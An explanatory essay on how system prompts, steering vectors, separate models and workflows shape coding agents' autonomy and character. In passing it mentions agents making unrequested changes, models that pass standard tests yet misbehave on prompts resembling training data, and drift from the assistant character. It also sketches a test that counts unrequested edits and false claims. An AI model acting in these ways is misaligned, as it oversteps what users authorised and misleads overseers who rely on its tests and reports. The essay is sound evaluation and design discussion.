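The simplest way to switch an agent's behaviour at run time is to state in the system prompt when each behaviour applies. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, by nilenso, compares the instructions in several coding harnesses from around the time of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Situation | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | Keep working and resolve it alone if possible | Ask the user | Ask in interactive mode; use best judgement otherwise |
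| The project is new | Be ambitious and creative | Keep the solution simple | No separate rule quoted |
| The code already exists | Do exactly what the user asked | Change only what is requested or clearly necessary | In interactive mode, confirm before going well beyond the request |

Codex's instructions explicitly call for exploration in one setting and care in another. On a new project, the model should "feel free to be ambitious and demonstrate creativity", but in existing code it should work with "surgical precision". The model must still decide which setting it is in, and some tasks involve both, such as adding an entirely new feature to an old program.

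Claude Code's prompt contains instructions for restraint throughout, such as not adding features or tidying up surrounding code, and it gives the model a tool for asking the user questions. Gemini CLI leaves less to the model's judgement because its rules depend on whether a user is present to answer. A harness can reliably detect a user's presence, but a model can misjudge whether a task calls for creativity.

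These instructions are almost the opposite of the models' reputations at the time, when users found Claude too eager and Codex too literal. One likely explanation is that developers write instructions to correct a model's existing habits. If so, a prompt is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. The complaints about Opus 4.6 suggest that repeated instructions did not fully overcome the habit.

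nilenso reports seeing differences when running Claude Code with Codex's system prompt, but gives no measurements. A better test would run each model with each prompt on the same tasks and count unrequested changes. That would show how much of the difference between the products comes from instructions and how much from training.

### Adjustable vectors and separate models

Steering offers finer control than instructions. *PERSONA (2026)*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, extends the earlier steering formula to several traits at once by adding their vectors. For two traits, it becomes:

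steered h = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

Persona-Flow, a part of the system, chooses the strengths, a₁ and a₂, during a conversation. It predicts which traits suit the context, then strengthens those and suppresses any that conflict with them. This works best if the vectors are nearly independent, so that adding humour doesn't also reduce care. *PERSONA* reports that they are approximately independent.

The method scored 9.60 on a personality test, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, and won up to 91% of comparisons in a test of adapting to changing conversations. Both tests measured personality in dialogue, so they don't show that a model steered towards humour in chat returns to its full reliability when it starts using tools.

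Predicting the context adds another way to fail, since a wrong prediction would apply the wrong character. A coding harness could avoid this by using fixed strengths, because the context is already known. Adapters would allow a similar switch.

A company can also train separate models for chat and coding. The prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex was about half as long as the one for GPT-5.2 and lacked its sections on autonomy and ambition. nilenso infers that OpenAI had trained those habits into the Codex model. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for dropping them.

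Using separate models prevents later chat training from directly changing the coding model. It doesn't remove habits that both models inherit from a shared starting point or shared training data. It also doubles much of the training and testing work, and is awkward for sessions in which someone alternates between discussing ideas and asking for changes.

### How the workflow changes boldness

An agent's procedure can affect its inventiveness even when the model and its manner stay the same. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, keeping each change that improved accuracy and discarding the rest.

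The agent mostly adjusted settings at first, and only 2 of its first 42 proposals (5%) changed the program's code. The researchers then gave it access to published papers, explicitly allowed it to change the code, and required it to cite earlier work or say that an idea was its own extrapolation. After that, 16 of 21 proposals (76%) changed the code. The share of proposals that improved the network barely changed, from 36% before to 38% after.

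Several things changed at once, so the study can't show how much the papers contributed. Permission to edit the code may explain much of the increase by itself. The study also covered only one agent working on one problem. But the model was the same throughout, so its early caution can't have been entirely a fixed trait.

The rule for keeping changes also favoured caution. An agent that discards every change without an immediate benefit can't combine two ideas that only work together, or return to an abandoned design. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring an unfamiliar idea every few experiments and letting the agent develop several designs in parallel. Both measures would encourage exploration without making the agent more talkative or playful.

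Some of the agent's caution seemed to come from the model rather than the workflow. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when the workflow allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project, it wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another variation on the current one. A workflow can therefore change how an agent explores, but it probably can't override every habit from training.

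### One character or several

Developers also have to decide how much a model's character should change between settings. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should adapt its tone to the setting but keep a stable character. On this view, Claude may joke in conversation and write plainly in a coding session, but its values should be the same in both.

The main argument for this approach is predictability. If a model's values depended on its setting, a company would have to test them in every setting and could easily miss one. Dubiński and colleagues found that their models passed standard tests but behaved badly when a prompt resembled the training data. If a model had one stable set of values, testing it in conversation would give some guide to how it behaves with tools, though the gap between refusals in chat and in tool use shows that this guide is imperfect even now.

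The argument against using one character for every task is that it would fully suit none of them. A curious model that offers five unusual ideas is helpful in brainstorming but tiresome when someone wants a refund. A model that is moderately curious everywhere might be too dull for brainstorming and too distracting for refund requests. Separate characters would each fit their task better.

For engaging style, letting only the tone adapt resolves much of this disagreement, since an agent can joke less in a coding session without changing its values. Inventiveness can also vary without much risk, as long as the agent tests unusual ideas before relying on them. Initiative is harder because the right amount depends on what the user has authorized. But an agent can consistently respect the user's limits even as those limits change, so it could redesign a new project freely and change only one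 line in an old one.

A company can't assume a model will keep a stable character by default. *The Assistant Axis (2026)* identifies a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to their usual assistant character, and describes their position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompts can push a model away from that character, and it can also drift during certain kinds of natural conversation. If someone had such a conversation and then asked the agent to change their files, it might start the work having already drifted from its usual character.

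Tests of context dependence should therefore include mixed sessions. A tester could joke with a model for twenty messages, ask it to fix one bug, and then return to the conversation. To see whether the playful manner carried over into the work, the tester could count unrequested edits and false claims during the bug fix and compare them with runs that began with the bug. The tester should also check that the model is still lively afterwards, because a model that became dull everywhere would pass the coding part without having learned to adapt.
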